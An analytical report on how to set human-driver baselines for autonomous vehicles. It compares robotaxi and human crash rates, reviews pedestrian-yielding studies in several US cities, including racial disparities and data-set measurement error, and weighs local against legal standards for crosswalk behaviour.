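Naturalistic driving data make it possible to measure crashes without relying on police reports. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) worked with Cruise, General Motors and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to measure the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national statistics were not a suitable baseline because they omit minor crashes and don't record how many miles people drive in each kind of environment.

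Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles driven by human ridehail drivers between 2016 and 2018 in cars with crash-detecting instruments. The study left out faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 mph. The drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,400 miles. That is 27 times the police-reported rate that Teoh and colleagues give for San Francisco.

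*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes about 2,000 crashes in 34.5 million miles of driving in SHRP2, or about 58 per million miles. SHRP2 is the US study that supplied the 38 near-crashes for testing the UN driver models. Human drivers hit things fairly often when instruments and video are used to count crashes.

The 372 Waymo incidents amount to 7.45 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the rate of police-reported human crashes but 89% lower than the crash rate of the ride-hail drivers. The comparison with the ride-hail drivers is rough because the Waymo incidents come from four cities and later years, but both counts include minor contacts.

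The ride-hail study has its own weaknesses. The two research teams' instruments detected minor crashes at different rates, and Cruise developed the statistical model that combined their results into one estimate, which it then used to judge its own cars. The figure for more serious crashes is more reliable because the teams' detection rates for them agreed. There were 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, or 11.76 per million miles. Cruise also halved the overall rate to estimate how many crashes the ride-hail drivers had mainly caused, assuming that one of the two drivers in a typical crash is to blame. That assumption is about the average driver and may not hold for ride-hail drivers, who stop often and in awkward places.

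UMTRI published the benchmark in September 2023. The following month, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation. That event counts as one crash in a crash rate, regardless of its severity.

### A crosswalk where Waymo's cars didn't stop

In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, wrote that Waymo cars often failed to stop for him when he stepped into a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. Some drove past even when he was standing on the small median halfway across. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield in one week. Many human drivers also drove straight through the crosswalk, where the speed limit was 35 mph, according to *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians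 at a Crosswalk*, a commentary on the column.

Neither account gives the number of Waymo cars that did stop, so the dozen failures don't give a yielding rate. Without a count of human drivers at the same crosswalk, the films also can't show whether Waymo's cars were copying local drivers or yielding less often than they do. The films do show that the behaviour was not an isolated fault. Fowler had already stepped onto the crosswalk, which makes these failures clearer than many of the Minnesota encounters, where the pedestrian was still waiting at the side.

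Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that a prediction shouldn't override a law that exists to protect him. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. A pedestrian on a busy street often waits to see what the car does. If the software was trained on traffic in which people wait for cars that don't stop, it may predict that she will wait. The car then keeps going, and she waits because it didn't stop.

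None of this would appear in Waymo's crash figures. The following invented example shows how a fleet could yield to pedestrians less often than human drivers do and still hit far fewer of them.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters at a crosswalk | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Vehicle does not yield | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Pedestrian steps out in front of it anyway (1%) | 600 | 800 |
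| Chance that this ends in a crash | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Expected crashes | 3 | 0.2 |

The robotaxis have 93% fewer crashes because they monitor the road constantly and brake quickly. They also fail to yield to 20,000 more pedestrians, who lose time waiting at the kerb and may give up walking there. Crash databases don't record either effect.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of robotaxi yielding since Fowler's column. Such a count would need far less data than a crash study. If human drivers at a crosswalk yield 40% of the time, as they did in Minnesota, and robotaxis yield 60% of the time, filming about 95 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human drivers injure one pedestrian in nearly 3 million miles, even on Waymo's high baseline. Fowler's street evidently had enough robotaxis for a researcher to finish the count within weeks. The researcher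 would have to step out the same way each time, so that every vehicle faced the same pedestrian at the same distance, and exclude vehicles too close to stop.

### Is "safer than human drivers" enough?

The case for using the average human driver as the standard rests on the harm that human drivers would cause during the wait for safer AVs. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying AVs only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected AVs to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A robotaxi that crashes less than the average driver it replaces makes the street safer, even if an ideal driver would do better.

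Others think the average is too low a standard. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so an AV that only matched it would be "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021). The UN's competent and careful driver can't easily replace the average here, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo gives the same reason for not comparing its crash rate with its own attentive-driver model.

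This objection is now somewhat weaker in Waymo's case. If its cars have 68% fewer crashes than the average driver, a sober and attentive person would have to crash at less than a third of the average rate to do as well. Some people surely do, but it is a demanding standard. The objection still matters for other companies, whose crash rates outsiders cannot calculate. Teoh and colleagues also point out that their result does not mean Waymo's cars are "safe" in any absolute sense.

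A stronger objection is that the comparison leaves out other problems with robotaxis. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, and argues that cities would save more lives by investing in public transport. It also reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's.

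Extra miles matter because total harm is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is too low for trips that replace human driving. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if the passenger would otherwise have walked, the trip replaces no human driving, and every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

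The average human driver is a poor standard for robotaxis at crosswalks, even for a fleet with an excellent crash record, because so many drivers fail to yield. A city that wants pedestrians to be able to cross would do better to set its own yielding target, such as stopping for 95% of people who step onto a marked crosswalk while the car still has enough distance to brake comfortably. Waymo's cars may already be capable of meeting that target, but Fowler's films suggest that they weren't doing so in late 2024, at least on his street.

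## How human drivers differ between places, times and data sets

A city that judged robotaxis by the average local driver would have to decide which drivers to record, and when. In Ann Arbor, where the university buses made their recordings, the share of drivers who stopped for pedestrians at one group of crosswalks more than doubled in about fifteen months.

### Two cities where drivers changed

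Van Houten, Oh and Dixon studied whether police enforcement and publicity could make Ann Arbor's drivers stop more often for pedestrians (*The Effects of High Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance to Pedestrian Stop*, 2018). They chose 12 marked crosswalks with no traffic light or stop sign and randomly assigned six to receive enforcement. The crossing in the bus recordings was not one of the 12. Chen and colleagues published the bus study in 2017, the year the campaign began, so their data almost certainly predate it.

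To measure stopping, a research assistant stood with one foot in the crosswalk and the other on the kerb, and an observer recorded which drivers stopped. Drivers who were already too close did not count as failing to stop. Van Houten and colleagues set the boundary with the formula that traffic engineers use to time a yellow light:

y = t + v / (2a + 2Gg)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v the speed limit, a the braking rate, G the slope of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying y by v gives the distance a driver needs to stop. If the road is level, the limit is 10 m/s, and the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s², then y is 2.67 s and the stopping distance is about 27 m. The car in the zebra-crossing example was 30 m away, so its driver would have counted.

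The campaign ran in five two-week waves. Plain-clothes police officers stepped into the six enforced crosswalks, and other officers pulled over drivers who didn't stop, issuing 1,658 warnings and 844 tickets. Eight roadside signs displayed the previous week's stopping rate and the record, and the city bought television advertising.

Van Houten had already run a similar campaign in Gainesville, Florida, in 2010. Van Houten, Malenfant and colleagues returned to the same 12 crosswalks about four years after the campaign ended (*The Effect of High-Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance*, 2017). The table gives the share of drivers in each city who stopped for the research assistants.

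| | Before | End of campaign | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, enforced sites | 28.5% | 65.2% | – |
| Ann Arbor, other sites | 34.2% | 53.0% | – |
| Gainesville, enforced sites | 31.5% | 66.0% | 76.5% |
| Gainesville, other sites | 36.7% | 58.5% | 77.0% |

The Ann Arbor report gives 62.2% in one passage and 65.2% elsewhere for the final rate at enforced sites. The City of Ann Arbor's *Changing Driver Behavior Study Final Results Show Progress* (2019) also gives the higher figure. Some of the other sites received signs in the roadway telling drivers to stop, so the rise at those other sites can't all be a spillover from enforcement elsewhere.

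Neither study had a comparison city, so something other than the campaigns may have contributed. This matters most for the later rise in Gainesville, where police said they had run no special enforcement since 2010. Van Houten and colleagues suggest that yielding became a social norm once most drivers could see others doing it, which is plausible, but they had no data on drivers' attitudes to test it. The size of the change matters more than its cause when choosing a human baseline, and the change is too large to be measurement error. In Ann Arbor, pairs of observers agreed on 96% of staged crossings.

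The bus study based its "automated" strategy on motorists whom Schroeder and colleagues recruited, also in Gainesville. Both sides of its comparison therefore came from cities where drivers' treatment of pedestrians changed greatly within a few years.

Suppose an AV stops for 50% of pedestrians at Ann Arbor's enforced crosswalks. Human drivers there yielded 28.5% of the time in spring 2017, before the campaign, and 65.2% in summer 2018, after it. The AV would have yielded 50 / 28.5 = 1.75 times as often as human drivers before the campaign and 50 / 65.2 = 0.77 times as often afterwards, with no change in its own behavior. At the other six crosswalks, the ratio would drop from 1.46 to 0.94.

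### Streets, paint and speed limits

Driver behavior also varies widely between streets in the same city. Before the Gainesville campaign, 7% of drivers stopped at the crosswalk by the police station, 3% at a multilane crosswalk near a high school, and 86% at one on the university campus.

On weekday afternoons in 2016, researchers watched 20 Milwaukee intersections without traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers yielded in 60 of 364 encounters with pedestrians (16%), and the rate at individual intersections ranged from zero to 60%, according to *Exploratory Analysis of Driver Yielding at Low-Speed, Uncontrolled Crosswalks in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*. Milwaukee Magazine's *Why Won’t Milwaukee Drivers Yield to Pedestrians?* quotes one of the researchers, Robert Schneider, as saying that not yielding is the social norm there.

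Drivers in Milwaukee yielded more often where the speed limit was lower, the traffic lighter or the crossing shorter. Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don’t Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* reports that they were 6% more likely to yield on streets with a 25 mph limit than on 30 mph streets, and 1.1% more likely for every 5 feet shorter the crossing was. The effect of crossing distance agrees with the Shanghai results on lane counts but contradicts the odd positive weight for width in the Minnesota regression.

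Even at a single crossing, a change to the road can matter more than any of these differences. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) compares an intersection in Portland, Oregon, before and after the city added zebra stripes, warning signs and a line showing drivers where to stop. The first car to arrive stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 2.8% of trials before the change and 55% after it. The two sets of trials were nine months apart and used different pedestrians, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold increase. A model fitted to the first set would greatly underestimate how often drivers stopped in the second.

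### Who is waiting at the kerb

The Milwaukee researchers also found that drivers were more likely to yield to White pedestrians. Streetsblog puts the difference between White and Black pedestrians at 2%, probably meaning percentage points. On their own, 364 encounters are too few to establish a difference that small. If half the pedestrians had been White and half Black, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4 points nearly a third of the time.

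Experiments in Portland provide stronger evidence because race was almost the only visible difference between the pedestrians. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three White men take turns waiting at a marked crosswalk downtown. The men were in their twenties, had a similar build and wore identical clothes. Over 88 trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the White men. The Black men waited 9.8 s and the White men 7.4 s.

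The later experiment by Kahn and colleagues included women and used many more trials. When the crossing was unmarked, so few drivers stopped for anyone that a racial difference would have been hard to detect. Once it was marked, the first car stopped for White pedestrians in 59% of trials and for Black pedestrians in 49%. Drivers who stopped also came closer to Black men, passing the stop line 71% of the time, compared with 48% for White men.

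The two experiments' results differ on some measures. The second found no significant racial difference in waiting time, and in the first, the difference in whether the first car stopped (56% against 49%) could have been chance. Both also used only a handful of pedestrians. Hundreds of crossings can show precisely how drivers treat those people, but traits other than race, such as how confidently they stand, might explain part of the result. At the marked crossing in the second experiment, a single Black woman supplied all the data for her group.

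A study in Las Vegas has the same weakness, since it used only one Black and one White woman. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* reports that the study found no significant racial difference at a crosswalk in a low-income area. But more cars drove past the Black woman while she was in the road at a high-income crosswalk than at the low-income one.

Drivers in Portland probably yield less readily to Black pedestrians, since the first-car results are in the same direction in both experiments and the difference at the stop line is large. The size of the racial difference is much less certain and may well vary between crossings.

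### How a model would learn the disparity

A logit model fitted to the marked Portland crossing could include the pedestrian's race as an input. A drop in the chance of stopping from 59% to 49% lowers the score from 0.36 to −0.04, so the weight for a Black pedestrian would be about −0.40. The model would describe the drivers accurately, but if it were used as the standard for AVs, a car that copied this racial gap would be rated as more human than one that stopped for 59% of all pedestrians.

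Leaving race out of the model does not fully solve the problem. Suppose drivers everywhere stop for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. In one neighbourhood, 80% of pedestrians are White and 20% are Black, and in another the proportions are reversed. Drivers then stop for 57% of pedestrians in the first neighbourhood and 51% in the second. A model that includes the neighbourhood but not race will learn those two rates, and an AV that follows it will yield less often to everyone in the second neighbourhood.

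Researchers do include nearby housing among their inputs. CTS reports that Minnesota drivers yielded less where there was multi-family housing nearby. This may be due to something other than prejudice, such as street design, but an AV that followed the same pattern would yield less to people who live in flats. Software that learns to drive from camera images could also, in principle, learn racial differences in yielding from pedestrians' appearance, even if race is not an input.

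Even a model with no inputs, which predicts the same yielding rate for everyone, is affected by drivers yielding less often to Black pedestrians. With equal numbers of Black and White pedestrians, it would predict a rate of 54%. Using that rate as the standard would treat pedestrians equally, but it is lower than the rate at which drivers already yield to White pedestrians.

### When the data are at fault

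The differences described so far are in how people drove. Two data sets can also differ because the driving in one was recorded badly, and it is often hard to tell which is the cause.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a public collection of 103,354 clips, each 20 s long, from the sensors on Waymo's cars. Researchers often treat it as an accurate record of traffic. For example, the simulated drivers in the Mcity test keep their distance using settings that earlier studies fitted partly to this data set. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the data set with their own recordings from Phoenix, Arizona. They made these recordings in January 2023 with a high-resolution camera on a helicopter that followed driverless robotaxis.

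The helicopter recordings have errors too, so Zhang and colleagues measured those errors first. For 60 stretches of driving, they compared the distance from their tracking software with one worked out by hand from the video. The standard deviation of the error was about 1.1 m along the road and 0.5 m across it.

The researchers then corrected for measurement error, which tends to make two sets of recordings look more different than they are. They used a method called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. Researchers can't remove the error from an individual recording, but they can add more of it, see how fast the apparent difference grows, and work backwards to estimate the difference with no error.

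Suppose the measured difference is 1.00 with the original error. It rises to 1.20 when the researchers add as much error variance again, and to 1.36 when they add twice as much. If λ is the amount added, a quadratic curve through these three invented values is

T(λ) = 1.00 + 0.22λ − 0.02λ²

The total error variance is (1 + λ) times the original, so it is zero at λ = −1. The curve's value at that point is 1.00 − 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.76, so about a quarter of the measured difference was due to error.

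Zhang and colleagues applied this to cars braking to a stop behind another car. They compared each of 38 Phoenix episodes with each of 775 Waymo episodes, using a measure that stretches or compresses time so that similar moments line up. After the correction, the Phoenix episodes still differed more from the Waymo episodes than the Waymo episodes differed from one another. They found the same for 13 lane changes. Short following distances and sharp braking were rarer in the Waymo data than in the Phoenix data.

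The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test for braking treats 29,450 pairs of episodes as independent observations, even though they all involve the same 38 episodes from Phoenix. A few unusual episodes could therefore influence thousands of pairs, so the published p-value (below 0.0001) is probably too low.

It is also unclear what caused the differences. One possible cause is smoothing. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position from sensor readings taken both before and after that moment, which removes noise but can also flatten sudden movements. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, averaging over a full second lowers the peak to 3 m/s². But the differences could also come from location, date or software version, because the Waymo data come from several cities before 2021, and the Phoenix data come from newer software in one city. Zhang and colleagues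 acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

The braking and lane-change comparisons mainly concern robotaxis. The evidence about human drivers comes from the time between one car setting off and the next in queues at traffic lights. These gaps did not differ significantly between human drivers in the Waymo data and those in Phoenix. Human drivers in the Waymo data set off more slowly than drivers in an American study from 2005, with an average gap of 2.89 s instead of 2.31 s for the second car in the queue. Smoothing might explain the difference, but so might nearly two decades of change in cars and drivers, including the arrival of the smartphone.

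None of these comparisons took place at an unsignalized crossing, but they are still a reason to be careful with any baseline built from processed sensor logs. The Mcity test's difficulty levels, for instance, are based on braking in the Argoverse 2 logs. If processing had flattened the hardest braking in those logs, some cases rated high-risk in the test would be more ordinary than they appear. Nobody seems to have checked Argoverse 2 against an independent recording in this way.

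Clip length causes a simpler problem. At the unmarked crossing in Portland, pedestrians waited about 28 s on average for a car to stop or for the whole group of cars to pass. A 20-second clip would often end before showing whether a driver stopped.

### What a data set leaves out

Accurate recordings can still give a misleading picture of human driving if they come from an unusual selection of vehicles, routes, hours or events.

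Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, used data from the same Ann Arbor programme as the bus study, but from ordinary vehicles. To analyse how closely drivers follow one another, they used 98 sedans with cameras and kept only episodes in which a car followed another for more than 50 s at over 10 m/s (36 km/h), with no lane changes. These filters are sensible for studying steady following and left 161,009 episodes, but they remove nearly everything a driver does when slowing for a pedestrian. A braking limit for crosswalks taken from these episodes would therefore be based on almost no crosswalk encounters.

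The route alone can make equally considerate drivers differ in their recorded yielding rates. In Gainesville, 86.2% of drivers stopped at the campus crosswalk and 3.0% at the one near the high school. If two instrumented cars passed only these crosswalks, and both drivers yielded at the typical rate for each, the recorded yielding rate would be 78% for a car with 90% of its encounters on campus and 11% for a car with 10% there.

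Time of day also matters, but these studies contain little or no evidence on how drivers yield at night, when pedestrians are hardest to see. The Ann Arbor and Gainesville teams observed in daylight on dry roads, the Portland team mostly in the afternoon outside rush hour, and the Milwaukee team during the evening rush. The Minnesota video was also recorded in daylight. An AV with laser scanners might do much better than people in the dark, or its developers might set it to be more cautious then, but there is no human baseline for judging either.

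### Remedies and their limits

To estimate a city's average yielding rate, recording at more sites helps more than recording longer at the same ones. Before the Gainesville campaign, yielding rates at the 12 crosswalks had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If those sites had been a random sample of the city's crosswalks, the 95% confidence interval for the city's average would extend about 17 points either side of the sample average of 34%. Filming another million drivers at the same 12 sites would barely narrow it. To narrow it to 5 points either side, researchers would need roughly 108 sites. They can find a problem at a single crosswalk, such as Fowler's in San Francisco, but can't estimate a citywide rate from it.

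A citywide average is of limited use when rates vary so much between streets, so researchers can calculate separate baselines for different settings. Huang and colleagues did this for car-following. On average, drivers stayed 1.42 s behind the car ahead on highways and 2.07 s on local roads, so a pooled value would describe neither well. However, separate baselines can leave too little data for each setting. Dividing crossings by two speed limits, three widths, marked or unmarked, and day or night gives 24 settings. The 364 encounters in Milwaukee would average about 15 per setting, with two or three yields.

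Huang and colleagues also publish the full distribution of drivers' behaviour instead of only the average, so readers can see whether an AV is unusual or merely different from the mean. For yielding, however, the most important distribution is how often each driver yields, and roadside video can't provide it. If half of the recorded drivers stop, every driver may stop half the time, or half the drivers may always stop and the rest never. An AV that stops at random half the time would be typical in the first case and unlike any driver in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same drivers through many encounters.

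A distribution that covers many places can also be so wide that it excludes almost nothing. In Gainesville, average yielding rates at individual sites ranged from 3% to 86%, so nearly any rate would fall within that range.

Renewing the recordings would have caught the changes in Ann Arbor and Gainesville. But an AV could then lose its approval because people had started driving better, even though the AV hadn't changed. That may be acceptable, even desirable, if authorities give developers time to adapt. It would be harder to justify passing an AV that had previously failed because human drivers had since become worse.

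As AVs become more common, new recordings of human drivers will also partly reflect the AVs' influence. If Van Houten and colleagues are right that drivers copy the yielding they see, a large fleet in a city could make human drivers yield more often if it stopped reliably, or keep their yielding rate low if it imitated impatient drivers. A human baseline recorded in that city would then depend partly on the vehicles it was meant to judge.

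A legal minimum avoids many of these difficulties. Because the law required Milwaukee's drivers to stop for people crossing, the fact that 16% did so does not justify accepting the same rate from an AV. An authority could require AVs to obey the law everywhere and use recordings only for matters the law doesn't cover, such as how gently to brake.

But a legal minimum would not remove the disparity measured in Portland. Oregon law requires drivers to stop once a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The pedestrians in both experiments waited on the kerb, so drivers who passed them did not break that rule. An authority would also have to require that an AV's treatment of a waiting pedestrian not depend on race. It could test compliance with a method similar to that of Goddard and colleagues, using matched pedestrians at the same crosswalk, but it should use many more of them.

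Another approach is to model a variety of drivers instead of one. *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that BERTHA, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, has developed and openly released driver models intended to represent the diversity of human driving. The announcement gives no results on how well the models match real drivers. Such models could make simulated traffic more realistic, since an AV has to cope with both drivers who always stop and drivers who never do, but they can't be used to decide which of those drivers the AV should resemble.

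### The case for a local standard

There is still a good argument for making AVs drive like the people around them, because other road users rely on what they are used to. Huang and colleagues argue that an AV should fit into the "local driving culture", because a car that behaves unexpectedly may be partly responsible for a crash even when another driver is legally at fault. They point out that other vehicles hit Waymo's test cars in California 13 times in 2015 and 2016 but only three times in 2017. This is weak support, because the first count covers two years, Waymo drove fewer miles in 2017 than in 2016, and the figures don't show that the cars had become more like local drivers.

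The argument is sound, particularly where few drivers yield. If an AV stops for a pedestrian on such a street, the driver behind may not expect it. On a road with several lanes, a driver in the next lane may overtake the stopped AV and hit the pedestrian because the AV blocked the driver's view. This happens often enough that Gainesville police have a separate offence for overtaking a yielding vehicle.

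The draft UN guidance recognises "national specificities", but a national baseline would be too coarse for judging automated vehicles at unsignalized crossings. Even within Gainesville, drivers' expectations on the campus must have been very different from those near the high school.

Local recordings are therefore useful for predicting what other people will do, which is a separate task from deciding whether to yield. On a street where drivers rarely stop, an AV can obey the law and still allow for local habits. At 10 m/s, starting to brake 50 m from the crosswalk instead of 30 m reduces the required deceleration from 1.67 to 1 m/s² and gives the driver behind several more seconds to notice. On a multilane road, the AV could also stop farther back so that the pedestrian and a driver in the next lane can see each other.
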